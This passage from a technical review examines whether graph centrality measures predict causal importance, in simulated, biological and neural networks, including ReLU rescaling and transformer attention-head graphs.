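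Only eigenvector centrality tracked the causal ranking reasonably well, and its advantage grew as the networks became denser. Dablander and Hinne suggest that the extra links raise the scores of nodes near the end of a chain, and that eigenvector centrality passes some of this increase back to the nodes that influence them. But when they drew the weights from a distribution with a mean of 0, so that positive and negative effects were equally common, eigenvector centrality no longer had a steep positive correlation with causal effect. They consider this setting less realistic, but the result makes it hard to recommend eigenvector centrality when the signs of the effects are unknown.

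Which node ranks first also depends on the causal measure. In the three-node chain, with noise of variance 1 in every variable, cutting the arrow from Y gives a score of 0.79 bits and cutting the arrow from X gives 0.50. Y ranks first on this measure, while X ranks first on summed effects. Dablander and Hinne got the same results with both of their measures, but neither measure counts a node's effects on everything downstream.

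### The same graph with different dynamics

Unlike brains, these simulations were linear and had no feedback loops. *Trajectory-Aware Node Contributions and the Limits of Static Controllability* (2026) notes that two systems with identical links have identical centralities even if they follow different dynamical laws, so a node can be very influential in one and have little effect in the other.

Harush and Barzel (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of information flow in complex networks*, measured how large this difference can be. They disturbed one node slightly, held another node's activity fixed, and calculated how much less the disturbance spread. Averaging over all the starting points gives a node's flow, $F_i$, which is a causal counterpart of betweenness because it measures how much a node relays. In undirected networks, flow depends on strength as follows, on average:

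$$F_i \propto s_i^{\,\omega}$$

The exponent $\omega$ depends on the dynamics, not on the graph. Its reported values are 5/3 for a model of population growth, 0 for an epidemic and −1 for species that benefit one another. A node with ten times the strength of another therefore relays about 46 times as much in the first model, the same amount in the second and a tenth as much in the third.

Changing a single number can reverse the hubs' role. In their model of gene regulation, the activity $x_i$ of each gene follows

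$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{x_j^h}{1+x_j^h}$$

where *h* sets how sharply a gene responds to its regulators. Here $\omega = 1-h$, so high-strength hubs dominate when *h* is 1/3 but relay less than other nodes when *h* is 2. A hub receives a lot of input, which makes it very active. Its neighbours' responses are then close to their maximum, so a small change in the hub barely affects them. When *h* is large, this loss outweighs the advantage of having more links.

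The hubs' role can also reverse over time. In a model where people recover from an infection and become immune, hubs relayed most of the spread at first. But they tended to catch the infection early, and once immune they could no longer pass it on, so the flow shifted to less connected nodes.

The size of an intervention matters too. In *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features*, van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2019) simulated 16 random networks of 10 nodes and a 12-node network of depressive symptoms in bereaved people. They used the kinetic Ising model, in which every node has one of two states and tends to match its neighbours, with some random noise. They pushed one node at a time towards one state for a while, released it, and added up how much the system differed from its undisturbed behaviour until the differences faded. They called the node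 with the largest total the "driver".

For small pushes, degree, betweenness, closeness and eigenvector centrality all predicted the driver node poorly. A hub's many neighbours hold it in the majority state, so a small push hardly moves it. This result partly reflects the design of the experiment, because van Elteren and colleagues gave every node the same push, which they acknowledge moves poorly connected nodes more easily. *The diminishing role of hubs in dynamical processes on complex networks* (Quax, Apolloni and Sloot, 2013) had already used information theory to study why hubs can matter less than their connections suggest.

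An information measure did better with gentle pushes. Integrated mutual information adds up how much a node's state at one moment reveals about the state of the whole network at each later moment:

$$\mu_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} I\big(x_i(0);\, S(t)\big)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, $x_i(0)$ is the node's state at the start and $S(t)$ is the state of every node *t* steps later. In nearly all the random networks, this measure identified the driver perfectly for at least one size of push. This test is generous because the best size varied between networks. The measure also requires a record of every node, because an unrecorded common cause could inflate a node's score. Estimating it takes a lot of data. The team ran 100,000 simulations from each sampled state, which is feasible for 10 nodes but not for a brain.

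When the team pinned a node to one state so that its neighbours could no longer affect it, centrality became a useful predictor and the information measure lost its advantage. In the symptom network, the driver was "sad" under gentle pushes but "people disliked me" under pinning. At medium noise, only betweenness identified the driver under pinning.

Ablation, like pinning, fixes a component's output, so centrality may predict the effects of ablation better than it predicts a component's influence in normal operation. However, van Elteren and colleagues warn that pinning can produce behaviour that never occurs in the undisturbed system.

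### Graphs that already show causes

If we know the direction of each causal link, we can tell the chain from the fork, but betweenness still doesn't measure causal effect. In the directed chain, X has the largest summed effect, but its betweenness is 0 because it has no incoming edges.

*Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams* (2023) examined betweenness and closeness in diagrams that experts draw to show what they believe causes what. A plus or minus sign on each arrow shows whether the cause raises or lowers the effect. Public health researchers increasingly use centrality in these diagrams to find leverage points, the factors where intervening should have a large effect on the system.

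The team started with a diagram of how social norms about body weight affect eating and exercise, and vice versa. They then made four other versions of the same system, using different but defensible modelling choices, such as adding intermediate steps or removing redundant factors. In the original diagram, the group's norm had higher betweenness than an individual's body mass index (BMI). Adding intermediate steps reversed the order. A health agency using the original diagram might run a community campaign, while one using the version with added steps might help individuals change their diets.

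The directed version of closeness was more consistent. Among factors that appeared in all five diagrams, it ranked the same one first in four of them. The researchers suspect this was a coincidence. They had no simulation or experiment to show which factor had the most influence, so they could not measure how often the rankings were wrong. They did show that the rankings were unreliable, because when two diagrams of the same system disagree about the top factor, at least one must be wrong.

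Betweenness also ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. Suppose exercise lowers a person's weight by one route and raises it by an equal amount through increased appetite. The two effects cancel, so encouraging exercise would not change their weight, but both routes still count towards the betweenness of the factors along them.

### When centrality should work

Some centrality measures do give exact causal effects in the right kind of system. In a linear system without loops, the effect of one node on another is the product of the coefficients along each directed route between them, added up over all the routes. A node's summed effect on all the others is

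$$T_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[B + B^2 + B^3 + \cdots\right]_{ij}$$

where $B_{ij}$ is the coefficient of the arrow from *i* to *j*, and each power of *B* covers routes of one length. In the three-node chain, X gets 1 from the direct route to Y and 1 from the two-step route to Z, which gives the correct total of 2.

*Time to Intervene* applies a similar idea to systems that change continuously. It defines a variable's total effect centrality as the sum of its effects on all the others after a chosen interval, so the ranking can depend on the interval. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) calculates social influence scores, but only after the analyst has specified the network, how susceptible each person is and where the intervention occurs. These measures can predict causal effects because they include causal information that betweenness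 lacks.

For an ordinary centrality score to be a good guide to causal effects, several conditions should hold at least roughly:

- The edges represent causal influence, with the right directions, strengths and signs.
- Influence follows the paths that the measure assumes, which for betweenness means the shortest ones.
- The nodes are similar apart from their positions.
- There is little redundancy, so other nodes can't easily take over a node's role.
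- The dynamics are roughly linear, so a node's influence doesn't depend much on the system's current state or the size of the intervention.

A centrality score gives two nodes equal importance if they have equivalent positions, even when they represent very different things. *What Do Centrality Measures Measure in Psychological Networks?* points out that suicidal thoughts and a loss of interest in sex can both be symptoms of depression, but suicidal thoughts are far more serious. The paper also warns that two questionnaire items may partly measure the same thing, in which case it makes little sense to ask which has more influence.

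Redundancy can make a node's role look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the earlier seven-node graph had a duplicate of D, also linked to C and E. D and its duplicate would each have a betweenness of 0.21, still well above A's score of 0. But removing either one would not stop any signal between the triangles, because the other could carry it.

Real networks may also reorganise after an intervention. *What Do Centrality Measures Measure in Psychological Networks?* describes a study of criminal networks that grew cannabis. Targeting people with high degree or betweenness did not disrupt the networks and sometimes made them stronger. Having many contacts made these people easier to trace, so their centrality indicated vulnerability more than power.

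### Centrality as a shortlist

The strongest defence of centrality is that it is quick to compute and can help researchers decide which nodes to test first, even if it doesn't identify causes by itself. *Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework* proposes this kind of screening for large causal loop diagrams, using a version of eigenvector centrality alongside other scores. An editorial on psychological networks, *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, says researchers keep using centrality despite the criticism because they lack a better alternative.

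The hit rate that would justify a shortlist depends on the cost of a wrong choice. If acting on a true cause brings a benefit *b* and acting on a false one does harm *c*, acting on a shortlisted node is worthwhile on average when the hit rate *h* satisfies

$$h > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

When tests are quick and reversible, a wrong choice does little harm, so a low hit rate is enough. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 components matter. Testing at random finds one every 50 tests on average, while testing from a shortlist with a 10% hit rate finds one every 10. In surgery, a wrong choice can do permanent damage. If a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, the hit rate must exceed 50% for the expected benefit to outweigh the expected harm. It must also exceed the rate that surgeons achieve without the shortlist.

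A shortlist based on centrality should also outperform other simple methods, not just chance. *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks* looked for treatment targets among the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and found that simple, non-causal properties of the symptoms outperformed centrality.

Experiments on yeast provide a large real-world test. Researchers had deleted genes across the genome and found 1,105 that were essential for growth on a rich medium. *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network* (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008) compared these results with six protein interaction networks. Hubs, defined as roughly the top 20% of proteins by degree, were more likely than average to be essential, so a shortlist based on degree would have saved some work.

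Betweenness added almost nothing to that shortlist. On its own, its rank correlation with essentiality was between 0.10 and 0.21. After Zotenko and colleagues controlled for degree, the correlation fell to between −0.002 and 0.048, and none of the values was statistically significant. Removing essential proteins broke up the networks no more than removing as many non-essential proteins with similar degrees, except perhaps for small differences in some networks. This counts against the idea that hubs are essential because they hold the network together.

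How often hubs were essential depended heavily on their function. Among hubs in densely connected groups with a shared function and many essential proteins, 76–85% were essential, depending on the network. Among the other hubs, only 13–35% were. Some of this gap arose because the team selected the groups partly for their essential proteins. When they shuffled the essential labels among proteins with similar degrees and selected the groups again, 62–70% of the hubs inside the groups were still essential. But the gap was larger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so a protein's function provided information about whether it was essential that its degree did not.

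A shortlist of central nodes may also offer no advantage, depending on how researchers measure the edges. *Essentiality and centrality in protein interaction networks revisited* found no clear tendency for high-degree proteins to be essential in networks of direct, pairwise interactions.

Any test of a shortlist of nodes must measure an outcome outside the graph. In *Centrality measures in psychological networks*, Castro, Gysi and colleagues (2024) simulated treatment by deactivating symptoms of depression and anxiety in order of centrality. They judged the damage partly by how many pieces the network broke into and how long its paths became. Removing central nodes is likely to change both measures a lot, whether or not it would help a patient.

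Even a shortlist with a good hit rate can systematically miss certain causes. Directed betweenness, for example, misses nodes with no incoming edges. Researchers can detect such omissions only by also testing some nodes not on the list.

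## How is a neural network turned into a graph whose parts can be ranked?

Researchers usually turn a layered neural network into a graph by making each unit a node and each weight an edge. The ranking of nodes by betweenness then depends on several choices that the trained network doesn't determine. The ranking can even reverse while the network computes exactly the same function. Attention heads need a different method, because no weights connect one head directly to another.

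### Units as nodes, weights as edges

In a layered network, each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and puts the total through an activation function. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2022) draws such a network as a directed graph with an edge from each unit to every unit in the next layer. For recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in, the paper draws a copy of each unit for every time step, so the graph has no loops.

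Trained weights can be positive or negative, and the analyst has to decide whether to keep the sign. La Malfa and colleagues keep it and define a unit's strength as the sum of its incoming and outgoing weights, with the bias added once for each incoming edge. Positive and negative weights can then cancel to zero, which makes any measure that divides by strength undefined. *Truly Sparse Neural Networks at Scale* (Curci, Mocanu and Pechenizkiyi, 2021) instead adds up the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights and uses the total to find the network's "main hubs", which are therefore hubs by incoming strength, not betweenness. Signs are also a problem for betweenness, because a negative weight would give its edge a negative length. Taking absolute values solves this, but the graph then no longer shows whether one unit excites or suppresses another.

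When every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, only the weights distinguish the units within a hidden layer. If all edges counted equally, those units would have the same degree and the same betweenness. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* (2018) describes this all-to-all structure as trivial. Deleting edges with weights below a cut-off creates differences, but the cut-off is as arbitrary as it is in brain networks.

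The choice of which endpoint pairs to count is less obvious. The standard formula uses all pairs of nodes. In a layered network, every path from an earlier layer to a later one crosses each layer in between exactly once, so a layer's betweenness scores, before normalisation, add up to the number of units before it times the number after it. With five layers of 10 units, the third layer's total is 20 × 20 = 400, or 40 per unit, while the second and fourth layers each total 10 × 30 = 300, or 30 per unit. Units in the middle layer therefore score a third higher on average, whatever the network has learned.

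Counting only paths from inputs to outputs removes this advantage, since the scores in every hidden layer then add up to 100. This seems the better choice for a network that turns inputs into outputs, though units in narrow layers will still score higher on average than units in wide ones. NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs, can calculate betweenness for chosen endpoints.

### The 2019 proposal to use betweenness

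In *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Davis, Bhatt and colleagues proposed using betweenness to understand deep networks. They believed they were the first to use network concepts for this purpose, although *Deep learning systems as complex networks* had appeared a year earlier.

In their method, Neural Information Flow, they kept the network's layout but weighted each edge by an estimate of the mutual information between the two neurons' activations, instead of by the connection's weight. Mutual information measures how much one neuron's activation reveals about the other's across many inputs. The resulting graph was therefore a functional network, like the ones epilepsy researchers build from recordings.

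Davis and colleagues tried the method on very small networks, using one dataset of flower measurements and another of genuine and forged banknotes. Both networks classified more than 96% of new examples correctly. They drew each neuron as a circle, which was larger if the neuron had greater betweenness. In a network trained on the flowers, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were central. The other two had an activation of zero.

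A neuron that always outputs zero can't pass anything on, so the graph was right about those two, but anyone could have found them by looking at the activations, without calculating any paths. Davis and colleagues reported no betweenness values and did not explain how they converted information into path length, a choice that can change which neuron is the hub.

They also deleted parts of the networks and measured the loss of accuracy, but this did not test betweenness because they chose what to delete by information flow and zero activation. To find which input features mattered to a prediction, they did not use shortest paths. They multiplied the information values along each path from a feature to an output and added up the products for all the paths. Multiplying along paths is closer to what a neural network does than finding shortest paths, as the next example shows.

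*CogniSNN* (2025) applies betweenness to a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses and whose layout is based on a random graph. The method uses pathways with high betweenness to adapt to similar tasks and pathways with low betweenness to adapt to dissimilar ones. Betweenness here describes the network's layout rather than its learned weights.

### The same function with a different hub

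Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input, *x*, reaches the output through two ReLU units, h1 and h2, which have no biases. The incoming and outgoing weights of h1 are both 2, and those of h2 are both 1. When *x* is positive, h1 contributes 2 × 2 × *x* = 4*x* and h2 contributes *x*, so the output is 5*x*. When *x* is negative, the output is 0.

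An edge's length is usually defined as 1/|*w*|, so the route through h1 has length 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the route through h2 has length 1 + 1 = 2. The shortest path runs through h1, so h1 is the hub.

If h1's incoming weight is changed to 16 and its outgoing weight to 0.25, h1 still contributes 4*x*, because 16 × 0.25 = 4, and the output is the same for every input. But the route through h1 now has length 1/16 + 1/0.25 ≈ 4.06, so the shortest path runs through h2, which makes h2 the hub.

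| | h1, weights 2 and 2 | h1, weights 16 and 0.25 | h2, weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution when *x* is positive | 4*x* | 4*x* | *x* |
| Incoming strength | 2 | 16 | 1 |
| Route length, 1/\|*w*\| | 1 | 4.06 | 2 |
| Route length, −ln\|*w*\| | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |

The same change that costs h1 its place as the betweenness hub also multiplies its incoming strength by eight.

*Path-SGD* (2015) describes the general property behind this example. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's function unchanged. If the unit has a bias, that must also be multiplied by λ, as the formal definition in *Path-conditioned training* (2026) specifies. Starting from the original weights, h1's route has length (λ + 1/λ)/2. The route through h2 becomes shorter once λ is above about 3.7 or below about 0.27, so a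 fourfold change in either direction is enough.

Other importance scores have the same weakness. In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier and then randomly rescaled its units. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, removed different ones after the rescaling, and the pruned network was much less accurate.

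Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested a method that keeps the units whose activity varies most. He rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared the units the method kept before and after. The two sets shared 35% of their combined units, compared with about a third for sets chosen at random. When he multiplied each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights, the sets matched exactly. Asiaee argues that any such method should give the same result for networks that compute the same function. Betweenness with length 1/|*w*| does not meet this requirement.

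These experiments used deliberate and sometimes extreme rescaling, so they don't show how badly the problem affects a trained network that hasn't been rescaled. But the function a network learns doesn't determine the balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that gradient descent, the standard training method, behaves differently on rescaled versions of the same network. So the balance in a trained network probably depends partly on its initial weights.

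### Repairing the lengths

In this example, h1 remains the hub after the rescaling if the length is set to −ln|*w*|. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers inside them, so a route's length depends only on the product of its weights' absolute values, and the route with the largest product is the shortest. The product for the route through h1 is 4 both before and after the rescaling.

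The product is also the right quantity for a ReLU network. As Gonon and colleagues explain, the output of a network without biases is a sum over all paths from inputs to outputs:

$$y(x) = \sum_p a_p(x)\; x_{\text{start}(p)} \prod_{e \in p} w_e$$

Here $x_{\text{start}(p)}$ is the input where path *p* begins, and the product is over the weights of the edges on the path. The factor $a_p(x)$ is 1 if every hidden unit on the path is active for $x$ and 0 otherwise. Rescaling a unit doesn't change any of these terms.

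The repair fully removes the effect of rescaling only for routes from an input to an output. A route that ends at a hidden unit includes the unit's incoming weight but not its outgoing one, so λ doesn't cancel. The route from the input to h1, for example, has length −ln 2 = −0.69 before the rescaling and −ln 16 = −2.77 afterwards. Closeness uses these lengths directly, so a ranking by closeness can still change. Betweenness doesn't change, even if the analyst counts hidden units as endpoints, because the rescaling shifts the length of every route from a given node to h1 by the same amount, so the shortest route stays the shortest.

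A more immediate problem is that −ln|*w*| is negative when |*w*| is greater than 1 and zero when |*w*| is exactly 1. The standard algorithm for betweenness, which Ulrik Brandes developed and NetworkX uses, requires every length to be greater than zero because it works outwards from a starting node and assumes that adding an edge always makes a path longer. All four edges in the original example violate this requirement, since h1's edges have length −0.69 and h2's have length 0.

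In a strictly layered network, we can remove negative edge lengths by dividing every weight by the same large number, which adds the same positive amount to every edge's length. All paths between two given nodes have the same number of edges, so they all get longer by the same amount and their order doesn't change. But many modern networks have skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers. Paths between the same two nodes can then have different numbers of edges, and those with more edges gain more length, so the order can change. An algorithm that accepts negative lengths would be safer, and one exists for any graph without loops.

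A larger change is to stop using shortest paths. Gonon and colleagues score each weight by adding up the absolute products of all the paths that use it. In the example, each of h1's weights scores 4 and each of h2's scores 1, with or without the rescaling. Betweenness, by contrast, gives h2 a score of zero in the original network, even though h2 supplies a fifth of the output.

The information-based graph that Davis and colleagues used also avoids the rescaling problem, because multiplying a neuron's activity by a positive constant doesn't change its mutual information with other neurons. But the graph then depends on the inputs used to measure the activity.

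### Hubs that cancel out

Suppose the original network gains a third ReLU unit, h3, with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of −2. When *x* is positive, h3 contributes −4*x*, which cancels h1's contribution. The network now outputs only h2's contribution.

With absolute values, the routes through h1 and h3 both have length 1. They tie for the shortest path, so each unit gets half of the betweenness and h2 gets none. Yet removing both hubs leaves the output unchanged for every input:

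| Units removed | Output when *x* is positive |
|---|---|
| None | *x* |
| h1 | −3*x* |
| h3 | 5*x* |
| h1 and h3 | *x* |
| h2 | 0 |

The betweenness ranking here matches the effects of removing one unit at a time. Removing h1 or h3 alone changes the output by 4*x*, while removing h2 changes it by only *x*. But the ranking doesn't show that the two hubs together contribute nothing to the output, or that h2 alone could replace the entire network.

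Changing the length formula doesn't help, because cancellation involves several paths at once and a length describes only one. Using −ln|*w*| produces the same tie. Gonon and colleagues' method also takes absolute values, so it gives the weights of h1 and h3 a score of 4 and those of h2 a score of 1. Keeping the signs makes 1/*w* worse, since the two edges of h3 then have lengths of 0.5 and −0.5, and the route through h3 has a length of zero. By La Malfa and colleagues' definition, h3 has a strength of zero, which would rank it below h2.

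Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but partial cancellation requires only weights of opposite sign. *Deep learning systems as complex networks* reports that many neurons in a network trained on handwritten digits developed negative weights and inhibited several of the neurons connected to them.

The weight graph also leaves out biases. If h1 had a large enough negative bias, no realistic input would switch it on, but its edge lengths would stay the same and it would still share first place.

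### Attention heads and the shared stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's attention heads communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that all heads share. Every head reads from this list and adds its output back to it, and the heads in all later layers can read the result. In GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the list has 768 numbers, and each head reads and writes in only 64 directions within that 768-dimensional space.

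The edges in a graph of heads therefore have to be calculated. Elhage and colleagues do this by multiplying the matrix describing what one head writes by the matrix describing what a later head reads. The product is large when the later head reads the directions in which the earlier one writes, and zero when it reads none of them.

Each head has four weight matrices. It uses $W_Q$ to compute a query for the current token and $W_K$ to compute a key for each token it can attend to, and it attends most to tokens whose keys match the query. It uses $W_V$ to extract a value from those tokens and $W_O$ to write the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues combine these into $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, which determines where the head looks, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which determines what it copies. If *W* is the earlier head's matrix and *W′* is the later head's, the composition score is

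$$C = \frac{\|W'W\|_F}{\|W'\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. The earlier head's matrix is always $W_{OV}$, but the later head's depends on how it uses what it reads:

| The earlier head's output affects the later head's | Name | *W′* |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Q-composition | $W_{QK}^\top$ |
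| Keys | K-composition | $W_{QK}$ |
| Values | V-composition | $W_{OV}$ |

So a single pair of heads can have three different edges. The score has an advantage over raw weights because the rescaling that removed h1 from the top rank has no effect inside a head. Doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ leaves $W_{OV}$ unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues used the score to study a two-layer, attention-only model. It indicated strong K-composition between a head that attends to the previous token and several induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This matched a real mechanism, because an induction head uses information about which token came before each position to find the right one. A bug in their code had hidden some other edges, and the corrected diagram also linked two of the induction heads to a head that attends to the last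 several tokens.

### Two ways to measure overlap

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the composition score gives too much weight to a few dominant directions. Suppose a head writes in two directions, ten times as strongly in one as in the other. A later head reads two directions equally strongly but shares only one of them with the earlier head. The composition score is 0.70 if the shared direction is the strong one and 0.07 if it is the weak one.

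Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures only how much the two sets of directions overlap:

$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Here *m* is the number of directions each head uses, and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two sets. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one set and any direction in the other, the next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. The score ranges from 0 for perpendicular sets to *m* for identical ones. In the example above, it is 1 out of a possible 2 in both cases. For two random sets in GPT-2 small, the expected score is 64²/768, or about 5.3 out of 64.

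Ignoring strength may not be an improvement, because a signal that a head writes ten times as strongly may well matter more to later heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, deliberately keeps the strengths when he extends the composition score to every head and neuron in a model. Yamagiwa and colleagues are concerned that the strengths also depend on how the model stores its weights. They found that a standard preprocessing step, meant only to simplify the weights, changed composition scores substantially.

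They compared the two measures on GPT-2 small, using heads that earlier research had linked to indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence by naming the person who receives something. They ranked all pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top pairs identified 36 labelled heads among the model's 144. The projection kernel had an average precision-recall score of 0.395. The composition score had 0.265, barely above the roughly 0.25 expected from a random ranking. The projection kernel also did better in two other small models, but the test covers only one task and counts heads that matter for other behaviour as errors.

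A graph that shows only the strongest edges will look very different depending on the measure used. Across all pairs of heads, the two measures had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19. Selecting pairs for a high score on at least one measure explains only some of this drop.

### Finding hub heads

Every head can in principle write to every head in a later layer, so the analyst again has to choose a cut-off. One option is the score expected by chance. Wang shows that if the directions are random, the average squared composition score is exactly one divided by the width of the stream, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036 in GPT-2 small. But 47% of the possible edges between heads were significantly stronger than this, so that cut-off would keep almost half of them. Wang instead compared each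 edge with others of the same kind that spanned the same number of layers, and kept only the exceptional ones. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges. Heads in the first two layers mostly wrote to many later heads, while those in the middle and later layers mostly received input from earlier ones.

Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for hubs by finding each head's strongest link. A head's inlet score is high if it is often the best match for earlier heads' outputs, and its outlet score is high if it is often the best match for later heads' inputs. These scores resemble incoming and outgoing degree more than betweenness. They are also biased towards some layers, because a head in the second layer can receive links only from the 12 heads in the first.

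Betweenness would be awkward to use here because almost every pair of heads in different layers has a direct edge. A head that passes along important information could still score zero, as relay D did in the three-node functional network.

These head graphs don't solve the cancellation problem either. Both measures are always positive, so two heads that write opposite signals along the same direction can have equally strong edges to the head that reads them. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do something like this, reading information from the stream and writing its negative to clear space. The graphs of Elhage, Yamagiwa and their colleagues also omit the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers, which Wang includes.

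The most prominent hub in Yamagiwa and colleagues' graph of GPT-2 small was L4H7, a head in the fifth layer (numbering starts from zero). It had the highest inlet score for values and the highest outlet score for keys. The team found that it was an identity head, which attends mainly to the current token. It reads from that token's part of the stream and writes back to the same place.

This explains why L4H7 has so many strong links, but it raises doubts about what they mean. The residual stream carries information from one layer to the next, so later heads could receive much of the same information without L4H7. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the head's contribution from what the stream carries by itself. Doing so would require changing or removing the head.

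## Do the units and heads that rank highest matter when they are removed?

Some do, but a high rank predicts the importance of a group better than that of a single unit or head. Removing a highly connected group almost eliminated the ability under study in some networks, but in others, removing the top-ranked parts did no more harm than removing parts at random.

Very little of this evidence concerns betweenness. One search of arXiv, a preprint server, found no study that compares betweenness in a weight graph with the effects of ablation, though one may exist. Most experiments rank parts by the size of their weights or by a measure close to strength. Their results are still relevant to betweenness because path lengths in a weight graph are calculated from the same weights.

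### Large weights

Magnitude pruning assumes that large weights matter more than small ones. *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in LeNet-5, a small early network, and in two much deeper ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The paper uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, so in graph terms it tested edges rather than nodes.

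Researchers set one weight at a time to zero, measured the network's accuracy, and compared the weights whose removal did the most damage with the largest weights. At most about 25% of the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by damage, compared with the 10% expected by chance, so size is a real but unreliable guide to which weights matter.

Noise probably makes the overlap look smaller than it is. One of the two image collections, CIFAR-10, left 6,000 images for testing, so accuracy could take only 6,001 different values. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so huge numbers of them must tie. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is more reliable in a small network such as LeNet-5. (They also report overlaps for the lower tenths, but the formula in the paper would make the ten overlaps average 100%, so it can't have produced those figures.)

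Changing many weights at once gives a clearer signal. The team added the same small amount to every weight in one tenth of the ranking, then did the same for each other tenth and for a random tenth. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the tenth with the largest weights accounted for 45% of the total damage across these tests, the next tenth for 15%, and the random tenth for 6%. The paper labels these figures as lost percentage points of accuracy, but each row of its table adds up to 100, so they appear to be shares.

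The gap was even wider, 74% against 5%, when the team multiplied the weights instead. That comparison is less fair because multiplication changes large weights more.

Finally, the team set a tenth of the weights to zero, held them there and retrained the rest of the network. The ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the top-ranked one. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy then stayed 10–20% below the original, but the results section describes a collapse to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes.

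When the team divided the top tenth into narrower bands, most of the lasting damage came from removing weights around the top 0.1%. The ResNets recovered almost fully from losing the other bands, so most large weights were replaceable. The importance of the top 0.1% may partly reflect the ranking method, which pools weights from every layer. A narrow band could contain much of one small layer, and removing it might block the signal even if each weight mattered little.

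### Units and their share of the work

A unit has many weights, so its strength might predict its importance better than any single weight does. Testing this requires measuring each unit's importance, but removing one unit at a time can give misleading results, as it did for D and its duplicate in the seven-node graph.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, dealt with this by removing many combinations of units. They gave each unit a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing the result of joint work among the participants:

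$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* units, and *v(S)* is the network's accuracy when only the units in *S* are intact. The term in square brackets is the accuracy that unit *i* adds to *S*. The fraction in front weights each term so that the sum is the average accuracy unit *i* adds over every possible order of restoring the units one by one.

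When D and its duplicate are restored one at a time, the first brings back the signal and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half, even though removing either one alone has no effect. The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit, so researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations in all but small networks.

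Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits. They compared each hidden unit's Shapley value with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. Every hidden unit had the same number of edges, so this average is close to strength.

The correlation between weight size and importance depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights during training. Without it, the correlation was almost zero in networks with about 50 hidden units, just enough for the task, and rose as the team added units. With regularisation, the correlation was high at every network size, especially under an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights.

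Dixit and colleagues suggest that every unit has to contribute in a network that is only just large enough, so the size of a unit's weights is little guide to its importance. In larger networks, a few units can dominate and acquire larger weights.

Regularisation may also reduce the rescaling problem. In the ReLU example from the previous section, h1 had the same effect on the output with weights of 2 and 2 as with weights of 16 and 0.25. The L1 penalty is 4 for the first pair and 16.25 for the second, so the penalty favours the balanced pair. Without it, the relative size of the two weights is more arbitrary, which would weaken any link between weight size and importance.

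A high correlation can also arise because weight size separates units that affect performance from those that don't. In regularised networks with 200 hidden units, removing the 160 units that contributed least had no effect on performance, while removing the other 40 reduced accuracy to chance. If the 160 all have small weights, the overall correlation will be high even if weight size can't rank the other 40 by contribution. In the unregularised networks, removing the top 40 units still left accuracy at about 50%, because performance depended on more units.

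The units that helped recognise many digits are "hubs" in the paper, but this describes their measured contribution, not their position in a graph.

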